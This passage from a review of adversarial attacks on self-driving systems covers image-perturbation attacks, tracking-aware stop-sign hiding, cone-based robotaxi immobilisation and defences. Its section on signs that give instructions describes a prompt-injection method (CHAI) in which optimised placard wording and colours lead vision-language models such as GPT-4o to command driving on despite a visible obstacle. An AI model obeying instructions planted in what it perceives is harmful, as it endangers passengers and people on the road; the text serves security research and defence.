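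Many attacks add noise to each pixel, which can leave visible speckle. Adversarial flow matching (AFM) alters the image through an image generator, which keeps the result closer to a natural picture. An encoder first compresses the camera image into a code. A flow-matching network, which has learned how to move random noise towards realistic images, then runs in reverse to find a noise-like starting point z for that code. The attack makes two small changes on the way back:

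x′ = D( z + δ₁ − (u + δ₂) )

The first change, δ₁, shifts the starting point. The network calculates the direction u from there, and the second change, δ₂, changes that direction. The decoder D turns the result into the altered image x′. This network gets from noise to image in one step, whereas earlier generative attacks needed many.

The search for δ₁ and δ₂ aims to maximise the change in the features that the Transformer extracts from the image. It does not use the planned path. Features from the lower 45% of the image, where the road usually is, count three times as much as the rest. A second term gives more weight to the areas the Transformer relies on most, and a third keeps the statistical spread of the code close to the original so that the picture still looks natural. The search takes 50 rounds, or about 6.7 seconds on a fast graphics card.

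According to the paper's abstract, the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. This is true of the transfer tests, but in the main experiments the attacker can also calculate how each change to the image affects the target's own Transformer, which is a much stronger assumption. Only the parts of the model after the Transformer remain hidden from the attacker.

Zeng and colleagues tested AFM on recorded images and counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. AFM succeeded against SimLingo on 87.1% of daytime images and 86.0% of night-time images. It succeeded against TransFuser on 88.2% of images from ordinary driving and 69.4% of those from dense traffic at junctions without signals, even though TransFuser also used lidar, which the attack did not target.

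Success rates were far lower when the attacker had no access to the target. Images built against SimLingo worked on TransFuser 12.8% of the time, while images built against TransFuser worked on SimLingo 46.7% of the time. AFM may have contributed little to the higher rate, because six very different attacks all scored between 45% and 51% in that test, which suggests that SimLingo is vulnerable to many kinds of disturbance.

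The researchers then let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes and altered only one frame in every ten. Without an attack, it completed every route. Under AFM, it completed 17% of the distance on average, with an off-road rate of 40% and 1.5 collisions per route. AFM's main advantage over a much simpler method from 2014, which changes every pixel in one step, is that its changes are hard to see. The older method caused more collisions (2.7 per route) but visibly damaged the picture.

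It is unclear who would benefit from that advantage on a real road. To alter the image between camera and model, an attacker would already need access to the car's computers, where forging a steering command might be easier. A car at 50 km/h also travels about 93 metres in the 6.7 seconds needed to produce one altered image. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting a few altered frames at critical moments or printing the pattern on a billboard, but they tested neither on a real vehicle. A faint change spread over the whole image is difficult to reproduce on one billboard, and a printed pattern strong enough to work from there may be visible. The experiments are better evidence that these models are fragile than that the attack is practical.

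Zeng and colleagues cite other attacks that make different assumptions. One inserts noise at the interfaces between a driving system's modules and lets the error build up until the plan fails. It requires full access to the model. Another, PhysGAN, uses a generative network to keep an adversarial pattern effective from varying viewpoints, which is more realistic for an attacker at the roadside.

### Signs that give instructions

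Developers add language models to driving systems to help with situations that are too rare to appear often in training data. For example, a car that can read "Road closed, follow the marshal" can respond to that closure even if no engineer anticipated it. But the model can also read a sign put up by an attacker, and may follow its instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a driving system built around a vision-language model. Such a model takes images and text as input and answers in text. DriveLM receives six camera images and answers a series of questions about what is around the car, what other road users will do and how the car should respond. Its final answer is an action such as "brake" or "turn left". The researchers used DriveLM's questions but put them to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5.

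A sign's colours, as well as its wording, can determine whether an attack works. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" did not change GPT-4o's decision to stop. When the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, the model's decision changed to driving on.

CHAI searches for a combination of wording and appearance that works across many images:

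maximise over π:  Σᵢ 1[ f( p, g(Iᵢ; π) ) = y′ ]

The sign's properties π are its text and its colours. The function g inserts the sign into street image Iᵢ, p is the question put to the model f, and y′ is the action the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that action and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of images on which the sign works. The method could also vary font, size and position, but the researchers optimised only text and colour to limit the number of queries.

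There are far too many possible phrases to test them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short commands and uses a report on how each one performed to suggest better ones. This produces a dictionary of up to ten phrases. The second stage starts with random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It tests a batch, keeps the best performers, makes similar combinations more likely in the next batch, and repeats. The researchers assume a black-box attacker who also knows the developer's instructions to the model.

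With GPT-4o, the optimised signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests on the images used for the search. The rate was almost the same on new street images, so the signs worked beyond the scenes used to optimise them. The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way, where the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen command.

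| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o almost never chose the attacker's action without a sign, so nearly all of its errors can be attributed to the attack. InternVL2.5 chose that action on a third of the street images even without a sign. Adding the sign raised this rate by 18 percentage points, but the reported spread around each rate was about 15 points, so the effect on that model is uncertain. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. If they are right, a model that recognises text more accurately may also be easier to hijack, unless its developer trains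 it on which text to ignore.

Both stages of the search contributed. In a separate comparison on DriveLM, in which the attacker always wanted the car to proceed, the full method succeeded in 84.2% of tests with GPT-4o. Phrases from the dictionary in plain black and white succeeded in 66.2%, and a randomly chosen phrase with optimised colours in 58.3%. The 66.2% result may matter most for someone attacking from the roadside, because it required no colour optimisation.

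In the test with the robotic car, GPT-4o's written explanation described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another example, the model followed the attacker's sign and chose to turn left despite a stop sign in the scene. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples. An attacker could use them to make the instruction less obvious to passers-by.

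Conventional adversarial patches did much worse in a related task, in which a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on. Against a third model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is loose because the language-based signs were tested on other models, but it fits the researchers' explanation that a patch has to force a particular final answer, whereas a written instruction enters the reasoning that leads to it.

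Burbano and colleagues tested no production vehicle, so their results don't show that cars now on the road would follow instructions on an attacker's placard. Their two models, both from 2024, had no special training for driving. The street tests used still images, and the success rates for the robotic car measure responses to photographs taken in varied positions and light, not crashes. A real vehicle may also have a map, lidar, and software that blocks a command to drive into an obstacle, and any of these might stop the attack. The attack might still succeed, since the paper gives no reason to think that training for driving removes the weakness.

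Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, propose an architecture with such a block. A language-based agent may suggest manoeuvres but cannot operate the brakes or steering. A separate program with fixed rules first checks each suggestion against limits on acceleration, the shape of the road and the space needed to avoid a collision. The design is conceptual, and its protection depends on accurate information about the obstacles. It looks promising against the signs in CHAI, because the pedestrians and the blocking robot were in plain view, but a collision check is unlikely to reject an instruction to stop.

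### Stopping a cautious car

Stopping is usually the safe choice, so an automated vehicle that cannot continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. An attacker can therefore disrupt a taxi service by making its vehicles stop, without causing a crash.

Zeng and colleagues saw a digital version of this in simulation. One of their comparison attacks shifted the colours of the camera image, and SimLingo stalled on all ten routes without a collision. They class this as a low-severity threat, which is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but less so for a car stopped in a fast lane or dozens of cars blocking a city centre.

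In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to force a planner to stop without false sensor data. Their attacker can only place ordinary objects in the scene, such as cardboard boxes beside the road. The researchers specified situations in which a planner should keep driving, for instance when an object is stationary and outside the lane. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tried many arrangements of objects that met these conditions, measured how close each one came to making the planner stop, and used that measurement to choose the next arrangement.

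PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from open-source driving systems. These flaws can make the car give up a manoeuvre it could have completed safely, even if the perception software reports every box correctly. They come from overly cautious rules, which developers can correct one by one. Developers have to do so carefully, because a rule that stops the car unnecessarily for a box may also stop it for a child at the kerb.

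A man in Denver immobilised robotaxis using only his car and traffic cones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began its service there in September 2026. By late November, police and company officials had linked him to at least 30 incidents, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. He would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, put cones around the taxi "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", in the police report's words, and throw eggs at it. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he sometimes drove off and left the cones in place.

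The man did not need an optimised pattern, queries to a model or knowledge of how the software worked. The cars apparently recognised the cones correctly. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. The Corolla also helped stop the cars. A human driver would have stopped behind it too, but could then have got out and moved the cones.

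The Denver case is harder to fix than the flaws PlanFuzz found, because a planner is usually right to stop for cones in its path, whereas stopping for a box beside the road is a mistake. If Waymo programmed its cars to push through cones, it would put road workers at risk. Remote staff could judge from the camera images whether a closure is real, but the car might still need someone on the spot to clear its path.

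The man's motive is unknown. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, notes that the Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, and suggests a possible grudge against driverless taxis. KIOS's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes how Safe Street Rebel, an activist group in San Francisco, placed cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis to protest against the use of the city as a testing ground. The cars stood still until someone removed the cones. The group did this dozens of times in a few months. Stumpf (2023), in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, reports that Waymo disputed the group's account of how its cars work and called the protests vandalism.

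The man in Denver needed little more than cones, eggs and time to carry out the attacks. Tangermann puts Waymo's costs at roughly $2,000 in total, while Cuthbertson reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would total $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 cars. Either sum is small for a company of Waymo's size, although the cars also had to leave service for cleaning.

The legal risk has also been low so far. Waymo sought charges over seven of the incidents, but the district attorney's office declined to bring any because the cars were not damaged. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that officials were still considering in early December whether the man had committed a crime. Prosecutors in San Francisco did charge a man who allegedly put a cone on a Waymo's sensors, but he was also accused of breaking a windscreen and damaging other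 cars, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*.

The Denver incidents show that a person with no apparent technical skill will repeatedly interfere with automated cars, in front of their cameras, for little or no obvious gain, although nobody there attacked a learned model. The egging of 30 taxis is weak evidence about whether anyone would go to similar trouble to make a car hit something. An attacker who only wants to stop a car can use a traffic cone instead of an adversarial patch. Optimised attacks matter more for goals that a cone cannot achieve, above all making a car keep driving when it should stop.

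## How a model's error becomes a dangerous manoeuvre

Many of the success rates reported so far count images or frames. The measure that matters to people in and around the car is the system-level success rate, the share of drives in which an attack changes what the whole vehicle does. Researchers have often not measured it. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain that studies of sensor attacks have no common test of success, and that researchers rarely know whether a given attack makes a car do anything dangerous.

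### Tracking and braking distance

Detectors often miss objects that are still there, so tracking software keeps a record, or track, of each object's position and speed. In every frame it predicts where the object should be, matches the prediction to a detected box that overlaps it, and uses that box to correct the track. It creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes it only after R consecutive frames without a match.

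In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) give H as 6 and R as 60 for commonly recommended settings and a camera running at 30 frames a second. To erase a stop sign that the car is already tracking, an attacker therefore has to hide it for 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds. They put the required model-level success rate at over 98%, which no attack of the time achieved. Even at exactly 98%, if frames were independent, the probability of 60 consecutive misses would be only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

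The distance at which the sign disappears matters as well. A car needs a braking distance of

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and with hard braking of 6 m/s², this comes to 15 metres. Hiding the sign only within those last 15 metres achieves little, because by then the car has either started to brake or can no longer stop in time. The attacker has to keep the sign hidden from the point where the car would normally recognise it down to the braking distance.

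Attackers can also exploit tracking. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that makes the detector lose the real box around a car and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracking software matches the shifted box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. After the attack stops, the false track keeps drifting for up to R frames, while the real car needs H frames to get a new track. On 20 recorded video clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hide the object.

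A patch on a parked car could therefore make the car appear to cut in for two seconds, which could cause an emergency stop. A patch on the car ahead could make that car vanish for 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres. The false cut-in looks more dangerous. Both cases come from altered video, not from a moving vehicle, but they show that the 98% threshold applies only to attackers who ignore the tracker.

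### Stop signs in simulation

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in a survey also titled *SoK*, reproduced three attacks that hide stop signs, including a later version of RP2 built for detectors. They drove a simulated car towards the sign at five speeds between 10 and 30 mph, in three lighting and three weather conditions. The strongest attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, yet it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two attacks never did. The car had begun tracking the sign from further away, and at normal speeds the software kept the track despite the missed frames. At 10 mph the approach took longer, so the detector missed enough frames for the software to delete the track.

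Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested speeds of 25 to 35 mph, at which cars usually approach stop signs. They filmed printed signs on a real road from distances of 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random, using the miss rate measured for the car's current distance. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

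The five combinations of attack and detector had model-level success rates between 5.2% and 71.2%. None of them made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The figure of 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, found no sign beyond 20 metres even without an attack. The ranges from 20 to 45 metres therefore all count as complete or nearly complete successes. On the same average, YOLO v2 missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The attack on the newer YOLO v5 had a lower reported success rate but a larger effect, raising the share of misses from 26% to 41%.

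### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then looked for what the earlier attacks had neglected. Their redesigned attack, SysAdv, still searches for a pattern in the usual way but averages over a different set of views.

Earlier searches gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but in a real approach the camera records more frames in which the sign looks small. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of s = f·L/D, where f is the camera's focal length. The sign doubles in apparent size between 40 and 20 metres, and again between 20 and 10, but at constant speed the first stretch takes twice as long and so fills twice as many frames. SysAdv therefore weights each size in proportion to 1/s², which matches the number of frames the camera records.

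SysAdv also restricts the search to the distances that matter, from the furthest point where the detector finds an unaltered sign down to the braking distance. A pattern that can fail in the last 10 metres can be made more effective further away than one that has to work at every distance.

The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line. Each figure is based on ten runs. FTE, published in 2022, is an attack on sign detectors.

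| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Size weighting only | Restricted range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

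On average, violations rose from zero to around 70%. (The 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required smoothing the pattern.) The model-level success rate rose much less, for example from 41.0% to 62.3% against YOLO v5. The biggest change was in the distances at which the attack succeeded. At 35 mph, with a braking distance of about 20 metres, the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres.

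Higher speed helps the attacker here, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found with ShapeShifter. A faster car must recognise the sign from further away, where it is small and easier to hide. At 25 mph the car can still stop if it recognises the sign about 10 metres away. Between 10 and 15 metres, the redesigned pattern worked in only 4.3% of frames before the researchers smoothed it, so a slow approach helps an attacker only if the pattern works close up.

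The original attacks' zero violation rates depend on the car's settings. In tests at 35 mph, the researchers limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s², which lengthened the braking distance to 36 metres. The original FTE attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Making a car brake more smoothly for passengers' comfort may also make it easier to attack.

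Attacks were more effective against pedestrian detection than against stop sign detection. An older attack, a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form and about 82% when redesigned with SysAdv. The original led to collisions in 100% of runs against YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, probably in part because of that detector's short range. But it also did so in 60% of runs against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, so attacks from before SysAdv could already endanger a complete driving system.

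SysAdv assumes white-box access to the detector, and the simulated car relied on a camera alone, so the study does not establish how often such attacks would work on a real vehicle. However, it shows that a low system-level success rate may only mean that nobody has yet optimised the attack for the system.

### Tests on four cars on sale

Few attackers have white-box access to a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer attacks on four recent car models. The four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

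The researchers built patterns meant to hide signs from recognition systems, using three published methods, RP2, FTE and SIB (from 2019), each against two publicly available detectors. Of the four cars tested, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of pattern and function. For each combination, they drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

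The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE, the most successful method in those papers, fell from 89.8% to zero.

The two remaining combinations defeated the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types of sign in all three runs, although their patterns were built without any knowledge of the car's software. One of them used RP2, whose paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. The average of 6.67% therefore understates how vulnerable that car was to these two patterns.

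With only three runs per combination, an attack that works on 40% of drives would fail every time in about one case in five, so some of the 28 combinations that failed may have a moderate success rate. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But they counted all sales of the five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents its whole brand, so the results are better read as four separate cases.

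### Stored signs and repeated looks

The low rate may be partly due to a design that Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they drove past the empty spot, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

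The fourth car also resisted every attack, although it stored nothing, so its resistance must have another cause. The simplest explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to its model. The slow test speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph they had about 22 seconds to recognise the sign over 50 metres, whereas at 30 mph they would have had less than four.

Storing detections makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. As a simplified example, suppose a car gets 20 independent looks at a sign and stores it after a single detection. A hiding attack that works on 90% of looks has to work on all 20, so its overall success rate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works on only 10% of looks has to work just once, so its overall rate is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

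A designer can shift this balance by requiring more evidence before the car reacts, which protects it from signs that do not exist but makes it miss more real ones. If the car stores a sign only after two detections, the appearing attack's success rate drops to 61%, but the hiding attack's rises to 39%, because a single detection of a real sign is no longer enough.

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the same idea into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

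SysHA = ∏ᵢ hᵢ^( d / (n·v·t) )

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^( d / (n·v·t) )

Here d is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, divided into n equal ranges. In range i, hᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack hides the sign, and aᵢ is the share in which it produces a false one. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, so it has d/(v·t) chances to store one over that distance. If hᵢ and aᵢ are equal in every range, SysAA is never lower than SysHA.

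The researchers recalculated the success of known attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. With white-box access, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but had a SysHA of only 6.6%, while SIB hid it in 87.1% of frames and had a SysHA of 45.1%. Across the three methods, the success rate of transfer attacks on six other detectors fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Measured by frames, SIB's appearing version looked much weaker than its hiding version, but it was the more dangerous of the two, with a SysAA of 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% as a transfer attack.

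These measures are useful for comparing attacks, but their values depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiments showed only that one second is enough. For a car travelling at 30 mph that can detect a sign from 30 metres, an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames has a SysHA of about 61% if storing the sign takes one second, but practically zero if a single frame of 0.05 seconds is enough. The researchers averaged over this range.

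Real looks are not independent, either. Consecutive frames show the model nearly the same picture in the same light, so if one frame fools it, the next probably will too. Suppose a pattern hides the sign on every look in nine approaches out of ten, and on no look in the tenth, perhaps because the sun has moved. It still works on 90% of looks, but its overall success rate is 90%, instead of the 12% expected if looks were independent. For an appearing attack that works on every look in one approach out of ten and on no look in the others, the overall success rate falls from 88% to 10%.

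Attack successes also cluster by distance. In white-box tests, FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car that stores signs would almost certainly recognise that sign on the way, whatever happened in the last few metres. SysHA captures this variation between distances but still treats frames within each range as independent. The simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues also assumes independence, because it deleted detections at random, which spread the misses out. On a real road, the misses may come in longer runs, which a tracker cannot bridge.

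Some attacks change a sign's label instead of hiding the sign. If a car first classifies a sign as "stop" and later as "speed limit 45", the outcome depends on whether the later label overwrites the stored one. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this.

### Errors that reach the steering

A car's camera records a stop sign in many frames, but the car has to make only one decision about it. Steering requires a new command several times a second, and each command changes what the camera records next. This closed-loop control can amplify an error, or correct it as soon as a frame unaffected by the attack shows the lane again.

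End-to-end models seem to have less protection from isolated errors than a chain of modules with a tracker. Zeng and colleagues forced SimLingo off its route by altering only one frame in ten, and *AD²* (2026) also reports that disturbing intermittent frames significantly degraded end-to-end models in closed-loop simulation.

The size of an error in a recorded image does not predict the harm. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt the text input of two driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The attacks clearly made Alpamayo 1 less safe, while Alpamayo 1.5 was more robust. The effect varied by type of incident. When a vehicle's path was already unstable, an attack that changed the path sometimes masked one failure while introducing another. Counting only one kind of incident, such as collisions, could therefore make an attack look harmless or even helpful.

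Physical tests of closed-loop attacks are easier on small vehicles. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two low-cost research robots that follow a track with one camera. A neural network picks a target point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The detailed measurements come from one robot, the Yahboom X3.

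Without an attack, the steering command deviated from its average by 0.018 on the robot's own scale. Altering each camera frame with the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 raised the deviation to 0.272. A stronger method, which takes ten small steps per image, raised it to 0.419 and overloaded the robot's computer, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%. The slowdown alone probably does not explain the steering error, because an attack that only delayed frames cut the rate by 75.4% and produced a deviation of 0.067.

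These two image attacks ran inside the robot's software with full knowledge of the model. They were also strong, as each pixel could change by nearly a quarter of the full brightness range. The attack most relevant to the roadside used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. It caused a steering deviation of 0.274, about the same as the one-step method, but required no access to the robot and no optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, so their results do not show whether the deviation led to a dangerous manoeuvre.

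*Beyond Crash* (2026) goes further, with an attack that steers the car along a route the attacker chooses. The attack, JackZebra, does this by changing the patches it shows to an end-to-end driving model. The search for these patches accounted for changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur. In a physical test with the patches on a phone screen, the steering followed the active patch, and the car completed the whole planned sequence in both test environments. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that closed-loop driving will correct for a physical attack, at least for an end-to-end model on a test platform.

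### From these tests to robotaxis

None of these studies tested a robotaxi, and each leaves out something that matters for one.

Simulation lets researchers repeat dangerous situations cheaply, whereas a suitable real vehicle costs about $250,000, according to Shen and colleagues. To check the simulator's realism, they compared a detector's responses to the ShapeShifter sign in simulation and on 20 real drives, and found an average correlation of 0.75. That is a good result for one attack at one kind of site, but it covers only the detector's output, not whether a real car would have stopped. A simulated planner is also only a substitute for the unpublished software that a robotaxi company uses.

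Tests with small robots add real cameras, real light and real delays. But the robots in the study by Nguyen and colleagues move at only 1 to 2 metres per second, and a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 2 metres per second stops within about 33 centimetres. Whether the recognition distance exceeds the braking distance, which decided the outcome for stop signs, therefore hardly matters at that scale. These robots also have no lidar to check the camera against.

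The commercial tests used real products but measured only what the car displayed to a human driver. A stop sign missing from the dashboard leads to a violation only if the driver misses the sign too. In a robotaxi, the software acts directly on the recognition result, so the same error could have worse consequences. But a robotaxi may also have several sensors covering the junction and a map that already lists the stop sign. Temporary signs were used on the car park roof specifically so that no map would list them.

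A map of fixed signs cannot help a vehicle detect a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt or a temporary sign at roadworks. Good results for mapped stop signs are therefore weak evidence about the objects for which a missed detection is most likely to be fatal. Curran and colleagues ask researchers to identify all the situations in which an attack leads to dangerous control. For a robotaxi, that would mean testing the deployed software at road speed, with pedestrian dummies as well as signs, and reporting collisions and violations separately for each speed and detection distance.

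## Making perception models harder to fool

Developers can harden a perception model by retraining it on attacked images or by cleaning each camera image before the model processes it. They can also run the model on many partly covered copies of an image and combine the answers, so that a small patch provably cannot change the result. With any of these methods, the model must stay fast and accurate on ordinary roads, where almost all driving takes place. Of the 115 papers on defences in the 2025 review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

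### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the model attacked images together with the correct labels. The developer tries to

minimise over θ:  E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε:  L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image and y for its correct label. The inner part is the attacker's usual search, limited to changes δ no larger than ε. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the worst-case loss this search finds, averaged over the training images. The adjusted model has new weak points, so the search starts again.

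This makes training take much more computation. A search with ten steps adds ten passes through the network each time an image is used in training. The finished model runs as fast as before but is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The limit ε also matters, because the model only learns to resist the changes that the search tries. A sticker is a large change to a small area, so developers who want a model to resist stickers have to include them in training.

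In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this and other defences on Supercombo and YOLOv8. Supercombo is the network in OpenPilot that estimates the distance to the car ahead. YOLOv8 is a widely used detector, which they trained to find stop signs.

The attacks on Supercombo altered the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead. The strongest, Auto-PGD, which changes the pixels in many small steps, made cars within 20 metres appear 34.5 metres further away on average. After Supercombo was trained on a mixture of four kinds of altered images, the average error was 5.8 metres.

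With random noise on the image, the retrained model placed cars that were 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training sacrificed accuracy at long range. However, average errors at that distance were below 1.5 metres for the other three kinds of images, so this may be an isolated failure.

The stop sign results depended on which attack the training had used. The researchers measured average precision, which falls with both missed and false detections. Under the one-step attack from 2014, training only on RP2 images lowered this score from 72.7% to 40.8%, so hardening the model against one attack made it more vulnerable to another. Training on the mixture raised the score under the one-step attack to 88.6% but lowered the score under RP2 from 89.0% to 82.0%. However, the model found 89.0% of the RP2 signs, up from 83.8%, which matters more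 for an attack meant to hide signs.

Training a detector to resist attacks on one kind of object may not protect it against attacks on others. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on patched stop signs, which cut the model-level success rate of the RP2 attack from 70.1% to 15.3%. But square patches on people succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% against the detector without this training. A car maker would have to train on every kind of object that matters, and on the attacks it expects against each.

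### Cleaning the image

Input cleaning leaves the model unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the image. Simple filters target fine detail. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated speckle but keeps strong edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds the brightness values, so very small changes disappear. Randomisation resizes or slightly shifts the image to disrupt attack patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

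Other methods look for the patch itself. Local gradient smoothing dampens areas with many abrupt changes in brightness, and Segment and Complete uses a trained network to find and remove regions that look like patches.

An attacker can build the pattern from features that the filter has to preserve. A stop sign has sharp edges and large areas of plain colour, and a filter that removed them would remove the sign. The attacker can therefore use smooth, broad shapes, or give the patch an irregular outline that the software does not recognise. The table shows model-level success rates from tests by Wu and colleagues, who digitally added patches to photographs.

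| Patch | No defence | JPEG compression | Local gradient smoothing | Segment and Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on a stop sign | 70.1% | 68.2% | 49.0% | 70.1% |
| Smooth pattern on a stop sign | 37.5% | 36.0% | 41.4% | 37.5% |
| Square patch on a person | 58.7% | 56.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% |
| Wide patch at a traffic light | 72.9% | 76.5% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Patch at a fixed position on a car | 91.3% | 89.5% | 64.8% | 64.4% |

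Segment and Complete worked well against square, noisy patches but made no difference to patches on stop signs. The smooth pattern was a weaker attack to begin with, but gradient smoothing made it slightly more successful.

Chen and colleagues found similar differences between tasks. Median blurring raised the stop sign detector's score under random noise from 70.5% to 94.6%, but hardly changed its score under RP2. Randomisation cut Supercombo's error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 5.0 metres at close range. Beyond 60 metres, it made cars appear more than 20 metres too close, even in images with light random noise, where the undefended model's error was only 0.14 metres. The car would have to apply the defence to every frame, so it might brake for distant traffic when nobody was attacking it.

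A diffusion model repairs the image more thoroughly. It has learned what natural images look like and reconstructs the picture in several steps, while keeping it close to what the camera recorded. Under the one-step attack, the reconstruction raised the share of stop signs detected from 61.0% to 94.0%. It also reduced Supercombo's close-range error under Auto-PGD to 5.0 metres. But the simple filters took about 20 milliseconds per image, while the diffusion model took one to two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

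### When the attacker knows the defence

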